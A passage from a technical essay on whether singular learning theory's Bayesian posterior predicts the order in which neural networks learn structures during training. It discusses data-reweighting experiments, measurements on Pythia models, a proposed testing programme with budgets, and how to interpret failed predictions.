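Another experiment is harder to reconcile with a posterior that follows the data seen so far. Lee and colleagues retrained the 3-million-parameter model several times, each time multiplying the loss on induction patterns by four during one 500-step window. (The paper reports five such runs but lists six windows.) All runs used the same starting weights and order of examples. Increasing the loss in windows before step 2,000 delayed the induction circuit or prevented it from forming properly. Increasing it in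 a window starting at step 2,000 made little difference to when the circuit formed, and doing so in windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000 made it form earlier.

A Bayesian learner keeps evidence no matter when it arrives. By step 5,500, the early and late windows would have added about the same total weight to induction patterns. Before then, a learner given the early window would have had more of that weight, so its posterior should have favored the circuit no later than that of a learner given the late window. The delay in training therefore suggests that the network's state determines what it can learn from the data. Each window apparently had one run, so the result needs more seeds, but the design directly tests whether training depends on more than the accumulated data.

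### More patterns and larger models

The matching procedure needs many patterns, so that some can be left out. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) obtained them without defining each one by hand. They measured the responses of all heads in Pythia-14M to 780,000 tokens in context and connected tokens with similar responses in a graph. They then used an algorithm to search for groups of tokens with many connections to each other and few to the rest of the graph.

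This produced 510 clusters. For example, asterisks that mean multiplication fall into different clusters from asterisks that mark italics. Different variable names after a multiplication sign fall into one cluster. Other researchers had trained a sparse autoencoder, another tool for finding interpretable parts of a network, on the larger Pythia-70M, and about half of the clusters (259) matched its features.

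The paper also explains why such clusters should form. It breaks the statistics of the text into basic patterns of which tokens follow which contexts. The response to a token is a weighted sum of the responses to these patterns, so tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar responses. Gordon and colleagues expect the response to a pattern to be close to zero before the network has any structure for that pattern. The step at which the response starts to grow could therefore show when the structure appeared.

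The clusters remained coherent when the researchers measured the responses in larger Pythia models, from 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A search from scratch in those models found only 241 to 358 clusters. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder in larger models and that responses to more patterns may blur the clusters, so the lower count doesn't mean that larger models have learned fewer patterns.

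Clusters from a finished network cover only patterns the network learned during training, so researchers should also search for clusters in posterior samples and combine the two sets of clusters.

Cost limits the number of checkpoints, because each head needs its own sampling chains. Baker and colleagues spent about $2,000 on one checkpoint of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and about $5,000 on one with 1.4 billion. Both models have 384 heads. At that rate, 29 checkpoints of the larger model would cost about $145,000, and sampling at different n would add to that.

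### Reweighting data to move a transition

Comparing tables shows only whether two histories look alike. A stricter test is to change the data, predict how far a structure's critical sample size should move, and check whether the step at which the structure appears in training moves accordingly.

Wang and Murfet (2026) show in *Patterning* how to choose the change in the data. If multiplying the table of susceptibilities by a small change in the data gives the expected change in the network's responses, then inverting the table gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired change in those responses. Strengthening or weakening the induction circuit this way means changing the weight of the tokens most strongly associated with it.

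They gave these tokens a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the loss and trained four copies of the 3-million-parameter model at each weight. With a weight of 0, almost no induction heads formed. Weights of 2 and 4 made the circuit form earlier. Networks with a weight of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

The direction of these effects fits the free energy formula, but it also fits almost any other theory of learning, since a network is unlikely to learn a pattern that does not affect its loss. The size of the shift is more useful for telling the theories apart. The pattern described earlier occurs in a tenth of the examples, reduces the loss by 0.1 on each of them, and adds 2 to the LLC. If its weight is a, then ΔL = 0.01a. The table below converts the critical sample sizes into steps with the map n = 0.5t, which researchers would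 have fitted beforehand to ordinary runs. The last column assumes that plain gradient descent learns the pattern independently of the others, in time proportional to 1/a.

| Weight a | Critical sample size | Step predicted by the posterior | Step predicted by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 3,230 | 6,460 | 5,840 |
| 1 | about 1,460 | 2,920 | 2,920 |
| 2 | about 647 | 1,290 | 1,460 |
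| 4 | about 282 | 560 | 730 |

The predictions differ by roughly 10 to 25%, so researchers would need precise timing and many seeds to tell them apart. They would also need to sample the posterior again at each weight, because reweighting the data can change the LLC as well as the loss. The weights should enter the posterior the same way they enter the training loss.

Wang and Murfet did not measure critical sample sizes, and their training runs would complicate the comparison. They prepared enough weighted data for about 4,000 steps and then repeated it until about step 20,000. In the original model, the induction circuit formed after step 6,500. If the new baseline runs had similar timing, the circuit formed after new examples had run out, so the number of distinct examples cannot determine when it formed. As a side effect, removing induction patterns also changed the responses to parts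 of words, numbers and opening brackets, whose critical sample sizes may have moved too.

### Choosing between two rules with equal loss

Wang and Murfet's second experiment comes closer to isolating complexity. They trained small transformers to judge whether a string of parentheses was correctly nested. The training data left out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in an invalid order, so a network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Testing the network on the omitted strings shows which rule it uses, because only the nesting rule rejects them.

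Since both rules fit the training data perfectly, the free energy formula favors the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet measured how each training example affected the LLC of networks that used each rule, then generated more examples of two kinds. "Almost nested" strings, which are valid except for extra closing parentheses at the end, should raise the LLC of the nesting rule. "Almost equal" strings, which have nearly equal counts but a mostly invalid order, should raise the LLC of the counting rule.

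They trained 100 networks on each version of the data:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

High accuracy means a network checks the nesting. Both changes moved the networks in the intended direction, and with more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks ended up using the counting rule.

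The measured LLCs support the explanation in only one of the two cases. The "almost nested" strings raised the LLC of the nesting rule and hardly affected that of the counting rule, as predicted. The "almost equal" strings lowered both LLCs, but lowered the nesting rule's more. The difference in LLC therefore still shifted in favor of nesting, but Wang and Murfet had predicted that the counting rule's LLC would rise. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for a method based on small changes.

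The results may also have a simpler explanation. To reject an "almost nested" string, a network has to detect that the final counts differ, so these strings train it more on counting. Many "almost equal" strings have a closing parenthesis too early, so they train it more on checking the order. Wang and Murfet describe the link between gradient training and the posterior as a hypothesis, and their results as further evidence for it.

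The task has no critical sample size at leading order, because the two rules have equal loss. Researchers could create one by adding a small, fixed share of the omitted strings to the training data, which would give the nesting rule a lower loss. If that rule also has the higher LLC, the posterior should switch from counting to nesting as n grows. For a loss difference of 0.01 and an LLC difference of 2, the switch happens at n = 1,460. If extra "almost nested" strings then raised the LLC difference to 3 without changing the loss difference, the critical sample size would rise to about 2,330. If the shared-map claim is correct, the network should then switch later in training, at the step that the old time map assigns to the new critical sample size.

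## Running the tests on large models and interpreting a mismatch

Most experiments described so far used small networks. Nobody has published a direct comparison of the posterior sequence with the training stages in a large language model. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, calls it a central open question whether singular learning theory predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects.

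### The largest models measured during training

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tracked the estimated LLC through the training of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the largest models for which such results exist. They also rounded each model's weights to a limited number of values and recorded how many values it took to keep the loss from rising by more than 0.5. A more complex solution should need more values, because fewer nearby parameters work equally well. Over a large part of training, the number of values rose linearly with the estimated LLC (R² = 0.98).

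This check is useful because nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer. But a tolerance of 0.5 is larger than the fall in loss during any of the last three training stages of Hoogland and colleagues' language model, so the check does not show that the estimates can distinguish such stages. Urdshals and colleagues also say that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler settings and probably differ from the true values.

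Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied one model in more detail. They measured all 144 components of Pythia-1B (128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks) at all 154 public checkpoints. They first used interventions, such as setting a component's output to zero, to find 26 components that complete nested brackets. This let them compare the geometry of the loss with a mechanism they had identified independently.

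SGLD, the usual sampler, did not work at this scale. Its chains moved each weight by several times the weight's typical size, which changed the model's predictions. Localization strong enough to prevent this produced samples that reflected only the localization term, not the loss. Ji and colleagues instead made small random changes to one component at a time and used only those that preserved the predictions. They also calculated each component's Fisher information, which measures how steeply the predictions change as its weights move.

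Between neighboring checkpoints, changes in a component's total Fisher information had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing that component, but replacing that effect with the median effect across all components gave almost the same correlation, 0.50. Most of the agreement therefore came from a trend common to the whole model, and a time map fitted to these curves would mainly track overall progress.

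A second measure, closer to the LLC, counts the directions in which a component's weights cannot move freely. Changes in this count tracked changes in the removal effect for components outside the bracket circuit (0.47) but hardly at all for those inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component grows stronger along directions that are already constrained. An important structure can therefore develop with little change in this measure of complexity, and a test based only on jumps in the LLC could miss it.

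Researchers have measured susceptibilities in models with billions of parameters after training, but have tracked them during training only in much smaller models. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* tracked them in a transformer with 15 million parameters as it learned to generate grids of full and empty cells in which a connected path of full cells runs from bottom to top. The measurements suggested that the network would learn this rule more easily from grids with a lower density of full cells, and retraining on data weighted towards such grids confirmed this. This shows that a local measurement can predict a change in learning speed, but the experiment did not vary the sample size of a posterior.

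### What changes with size

The full posterior of a large model cannot feasibly be sampled. *Patterning in Practice* points out that it may be spread over many separate basins, or valleys of the loss, whereas local sampling covers only the one around the trained model. Some basins are copies of each other. Each of Pythia-1B's 16 layers has eight attention heads, and rearranging the heads within the layers gives about 10⁷³ parameter settings that compute the same function. Missing these copies does not matter, but other basins may contain different solutions, and nobody has a list of them. Even local sampling takes more memory than training, according to *Timaeus in 2024*, a progress report by a research group that develops these methods.

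Without a list of solutions, researchers have to define phases by the structures they can detect, and a structure in a large model may not belong to any one component. In Pythia-1B, the eight heads of the first layer can partly replace each other, so removing all eight together has a far larger effect than the summed effects of removing each one separately. A researcher who used a single head to date this structure would get the wrong training step.

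Public checkpoints may also be too far apart. The Pythia releases have checkpoints at powers of two up to step 512 and then every 1,000 steps (*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, 2026). Each step used about 2 million tokens (*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, 2025), so almost a billion tokens separate steps 512 and 1,000. If two structures form in that interval, the checkpoints cannot show which came first. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* used about 20 checkpoints per model, roughly one every 20 billion tokens, which is too coarse for the earliest structures.

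Finally, many transitions overlap. If a model acquires 1,000 structures over 100,000 steps and each takes 2,000 steps to form, then on average 20 are forming at any moment. The total loss then falls smoothly, and researchers cannot attribute a change in the whole model's LLC to any one structure.

### A ladder of model sizes

Researchers could feasibly start with models small enough for posterior sampling and use them to make predictions for larger ones. In every model, they need structures whose appearance during training they can date, such as common bigrams and the induction circuit. These two nearly always appear in the same order, so they are poor tests of the order of learning, but they can help fit the time map.

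The actual test would use patterns researchers add to the training text. For example, a rare marker word could always be followed by the same word, or by a word that depends on two earlier ones. Researchers can set how often each pattern occurs and how much it reduces the loss, and can vary its complexity by changing the rule. Twelve patterns give 66 pairs, and researchers should choose the patterns so that the free energy formula and a ranking by loss reduction order at least 16 of those pairs differently.

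The program would then have these steps:

1. In the smallest models, estimate the critical sample size of each pattern with posterior chains that start from both a simple and a complex solution.
2. Train the same models with two optimizers and two learning-rate schedules, and fit a simple time map for each combination.
3. Measure how each pattern's LLC and loss reduction change with model size, and extrapolate to the larger models.
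4. Publish the predicted orders, steps and margins of error before training the larger models.
5. Train the larger models and score the predictions against the table of refuting outcomes.

The predictions also have to be more accurate than assuming that large models learn the patterns in the same order as small ones. That assumption may work well, because *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* reports that models of different sizes go through the same phases. Patterns whose predicted order changes with model size would be the most informative.

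Varying the optimizer shows whether the order of the stages depends on the task or the training method. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), all attention heads first focused on the most important positions in the input and later specialized in different patterns. This happened with different optimizers, starting weights and dataset sizes. With little data, networks whose training stopped early also came close to simple solutions that use only the most important positions. The task is a good candidate for tests on the smallest models, since a posterior measured on it might go through the same stages in the same order. But the paper also explains the stages through gradient dynamics alone, so a match between the posterior and training would not be enough to favor the Bayesian explanation.

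### An illustrative budget

The budget below assumes 20 billion tokens per run and uses the common rule that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Each seed has four runs, one for each combination of optimizer and schedule.

| Parameters | Seeds | Runs | Operations in total | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5 | 20 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | Sample the posterior and fit the time maps |
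| 3 million | 5 | 20 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | Sample the posterior and fit the time maps |
| 15 million | 5 | 20 | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | Measure the effect of model size |
| 70 million | 3 | 12 | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | Final rehearsal before fixing the predictions |
| 410 million | 2 | 8 | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | Test the predictions |
| 1.4 billion | 1 | 4 | 6.7 × 10²⁰ | Test the predictions |

The 84 runs take about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. One processor that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 70 days, which would cost about $5,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. With batches of 500,000 tokens, each run has 40,000 steps. Saving a checkpoint each time the step count grows by 5%, starting at step 100, produces about 123 checkpoints per run. The Pythia models have more checkpoints, but this spacing separates early transitions much better.

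Sampling costs more than training. At the prices Baker and colleagues paid, measuring susceptibilities at ten checkpoints in two runs of each of the two largest sizes would cost $140,000. Researchers should therefore first use behavior to find when each structure forms, then run the sampler only near those transitions. The full grid of subset sizes and step counts is affordable only for the two smallest models, where eleven nested subsets, five shuffles and two starting points require 110 posterior chains per size.

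### If the optimizer was stuck

Suppose the posterior favors phase B at the relevant sample size, but training stays in phase A. One possible explanation is that a ridge of high loss separates the two phases. To test this, researchers can start training in B with the ordinary data and settings. In a small model, a posterior sample can supply the starting weights. In a larger model, researchers can give the pattern associated with B more weight in the loss until the network learns it, then return to the ordinary data.

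If the network leaves B and settles in A, the optimizer was not stuck in A but tends toward it, even though the posterior gives more probability to B. If the network stays in B, the optimizer may still have been stuck in A, but the evidence is weak because a ridge can trap a run on either side. Comparing how often runs cross in each direction is more informative. Suppose 10 of 200 runs that start in A move to B, while 40 of 200 that start in B move to A in the same number of steps. If these rates persisted, about 80% of runs would eventually be in A, contrary to the posterior.

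The explanation also predicts how waiting times change with training noise. Under the Arrhenius law in chemistry, the waiting time to cross a barrier is proportional to exp(E/T), where E is the height of the barrier and T is the temperature. A higher learning rate or a smaller batch makes training noisier, which acts roughly like raising the temperature. If the waiting time is 10·exp(E/T) steps and E/T is 8, a crossing takes about 30,000 steps on average. Doubling T reduces this to about 550 steps.

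*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests a rate law of this kind on modular arithmetic and on the toy model of superposition. Its experiments recovered some known scaling laws but also found clear departures from theory, so researchers should verify the rate law in each new setting. No published study seems to have tried the restart from the phase the posterior favors.

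If a confirmed barrier reversed the order of two transitions, the same-order claim still fails for that optimizer.

### If lower-order terms mattered

The constant terms that the leading-order formula leaves out matter less at larger n, so researchers could repeat the experiment with a smaller loss difference, which moves the swap to a larger sample size. However, the effect of the constants shrinks slowly. With an LLC difference of 2 and a loss difference of 0.01, including a constant of 3 against the complex phase moves the swap from n = 1,460 to 1,800, or 23%. With a loss difference of 0.0001, the same constant moves it from about 248,000 to 281,000, or 13%.

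A better check is to calculate how large the constant would have to be. In the earlier P and Q example, the formula puts Q first, at n = 1,460, and P second, at 4,170. If training learns P first, a constant term could explain this only by delaying Q beyond 4,170, which requires a constant of about 25. The prior probability of Q's region would then have to be about 70 billion times lower than the formula assumed. In the toy model of superposition, the corresponding constant was 2.75. Larger networks can have larger constants, but researchers can measure the constants in the small models by sampling at a series of temperatures. If the measured constant is far below 25, it can't explain the mismatch.

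### If the phases or the LLC were wrong

A failed prediction may also mean that the researchers defined the phases badly, for example by treating two different solutions as one. They can redraw the boundaries between phases using half of the seeds and test the new phases on the other half. The new boundaries must apply equally to checkpoints and posterior samples. If the prediction succeeds only on the seeds used to redraw the boundaries, they were fitted to the result.

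Errors in LLC estimates are harder to rule out. Researchers calibrate samplers on deep linear networks, but in *From Global to Local* the exact LLC of large networks was available only for specially constructed parameter settings. For generic settings, it could be calculated only for networks with up to about 10,000 parameters. A sampler that passes these tests can still fail on a transformer.

If both estimators predict the same wrong order at all reasonable sampler settings, estimation error is unlikely to explain the mismatch. If the predicted order depends on the settings, the test is inconclusive, even if one of them gives the right order.

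### If training follows a tempered posterior

Max Hennick and Stijn De Baerdemacker propose a more specific explanation in *Almost Bayesian*. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material whose pores are regions of low loss. In ordinary diffusion, a particle moves a distance proportional to the square root of time. Late in training, the weights of their networks moved more slowly than that.

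In their model, the speed of diffusion depends on the LLC and on the spectral dimension dₛ, which measures how quickly the optimizer reaches new parameter settings. The diffusion coefficient is

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/dₛ)

where ξ is the length scale at which one describes the movement. If D is constant within a region and the optimizer has settled there, the probability of finding it at w is proportional to exp(−γL(w)/D), where γ is a constant that sets the strength of the gradient. The posterior has n in place of γ/D. Within the region, the optimizer therefore behaves like a posterior at a different temperature, with no prior term.

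To check this, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many small networks to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, and used SGLD to approximate the posterior. Stochastic gradient descent favored one cluster of solutions. After they corrected for the temperature, the proportion of solutions in each cluster almost matched that of the posterior. But they chose ξ by comparing the predicted and measured distributions of the trained networks, so some of the agreement comes from the fit.

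They also studied language models with up to 33 million parameters, but for these they measured only how far the weights moved over time and did not test whether the solutions matched a posterior. They calculated dₛ from that movement and the estimated LLC, λ, so their theoretical limit, dₛ ≤ λ, is equivalent to the weights moving no faster than in ordinary diffusion.

The result does not cover the transitions themselves. It assumes that the LLC is roughly constant within the region. According to the paper, this should hold away from transitions. The result describes the distribution within one region, not how many runs end in each of two distant phases. The theory assumes large batches and does not cover Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. The published abstract limits the claim to "vanilla SGD" and adds that the steady state may not exist.

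A tempered posterior can explain why a transition comes late, but with a single temperature it cannot explain a reversed order. At β = 1/4, for example, the critical sample sizes of Q and P both become four times as large, and Q still comes first. The order also stays the same if the temperature changes during training, as long as nβ keeps growing.

The order can change if each phase has its own temperature, which the formula for D allows. With ξ = 0.5 and dₛ = 20, a phase with an LLC of 30 has D = 2 and one with an LLC of 40 has D = 4, so the optimizer behaves as if it had half as much data in the more complex phase. Using this to explain a reversed order requires first deriving how phases with different temperatures compete, then fixing ξ and dₛ on some runs and predicting the order in others. In small models, researchers can also sample the posterior at many temperatures. If no single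 temperature reproduces the proportions of phases among trained networks, simple tempering does not explain them.

### Whether the formula holds at realistic sample sizes

The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises a more basic objection, about the posterior itself. It argues that large networks may never reach the sample sizes at which the free energy formula becomes accurate. The essay accepts that the formula is exact for a fixed network as n goes to infinity, but in the worst case the necessary n grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters.

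The formula can fail even in a simple case. Suppose a model has a million parameters, each with a standard normal prior, and the loss rises by only a·w² in each direction, with a = 10⁻⁶. Each direction contributes exactly ½ log(1 + 2na) to the free energy, so at n = 1,000 the total is about 1,000. But because every direction has some curvature, the exact LLC is 500,000, and λ log n is about 3.5 million. Treating the directions as perfectly flat is also wrong, because it gives an LLC of zero and omits the contribution of 1,000, which can easily change which phase dominates.

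This example also illustrates the essay's second point, that small imperfections in how a network represents a function can remove the exactly degenerate directions that singular learning theory requires for a low LLC (λ). *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves that the number of directions in which the loss curves at a minimum is at most 2λ. So if an imperfection gives all d directions a slight curvature, λ must be d/2, as in a regular model.

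The essay gives two examples from Bayesian learning in which the singular theory fails. In the first, a network learns modular addition, and a theory for wide networks correctly predicts that each neuron's weights behave like random draws from a common distribution. The leading part of the free energy is then proportional to the number of neurons and does not come from a region around any one singular solution. In the second, the product of two matrices must equal a given weight matrix whose singular values shrink gradually, as in real networks. The singular theory needs a clear gap between the large singular values and those that are exactly zero. Without that gap, it predicts the wrong growth of the free energy with n.

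Measurements in Pythia-1B point to the same problem. If the formula held, the estimated LLC would level off as the inverse temperature rose. Ji and colleagues found that the curvature part of the estimate kept growing, roughly as the 0.6 power of the inverse temperature over the upper part of the range they examined. They found no gap between constrained and free directions, so raising the inverse temperature keeps adding directions to the count.

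Such growth can change a predicted critical sample size more than tenfold. Suppose two phases differ in loss by 0.01 and in estimated LLC by 2, which gives a critical size of 1,460 by the usual formula. If the LLC difference actually grows as (nβ)^0.6 throughout, the critical size depends on the temperature at which the difference was measured. A difference of 2 measured at nβ = 1,000 gives a critical size near 64, while the same difference measured at nβ = 22 gives one near 19,700.

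These figures come from the integral over temperatures described earlier, which does not assume that the LLC is constant. Using this integral instead of λ log n is the best reply to the objection. In the example with a million nearly flat directions, the integral gives the correct value of about 1,000. However, it requires many more samples.

High dimension alone does not make a theory based on the LLC useless. Muta and Imaizumi also bound the number of functions needed to approximate every network near an optimal solution to a given accuracy. The bound depends on the LLC and not explicitly on the number of parameters. However, it assumes that the network can represent the truth exactly, holds only for accuracies coarser than some limit, and concerns the variety of functions rather than the free energy. The essay acknowledges that worst cases may be atypical. It also values much of the experimental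 work, but would describe it in terms of free energy and susceptibility without relying on singularities.

If the formula failed, predictions based on LLC rankings would be invalid, including the successful ones. The correspondence between the posterior and training could still hold. The posterior would still change with sample size, and researchers could compare it with training wherever they can sample it directly.

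### When the claim loses its content

With five explanations available, researchers could dismiss most failed predictions. If each explanation appears to fit a third of failed predictions by chance, independently of the others, 87% of failed predictions will appear to fit at least one explanation. An explanation should therefore count only if its check could have rejected it and it correctly predicts the result of a new run.

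Researchers must apply the same checks to successful predictions as to failures. Suppose the posterior correctly predicts 8 of 16 disputed pairs, as many as guessing would be expected to get. If researchers check only the failures and exclude 5 of them because the LLC estimates were unstable, the score rises to 8 out of 11. If the estimates were just as unstable for 5 of the successes, excluding those too gives the fair score, 3 out of 6.

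Before the large runs, researchers should decide how many exclusions make a test inconclusive and what to do if several model sizes in a row give inconclusive results. In that case, it would be reasonable to withdraw the claim for models of that kind until better measurements exist. A narrower claim, for example about plain stochastic gradient descent with large batches, can replace the original if it passes a test on new runs.

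If defenders of the claim can choose a temperature for each phase, the constant terms and the phase boundaries after seeing the results, they can reproduce any order of learning, and the claim has no content. Such a claim could not support practical uses either. Wang and Murfet state that their reasoning for shaping a network through its training data assumes that gradient descent finds solutions the posterior favors. That assumption is useful only if it lets researchers identify those solutions before training.
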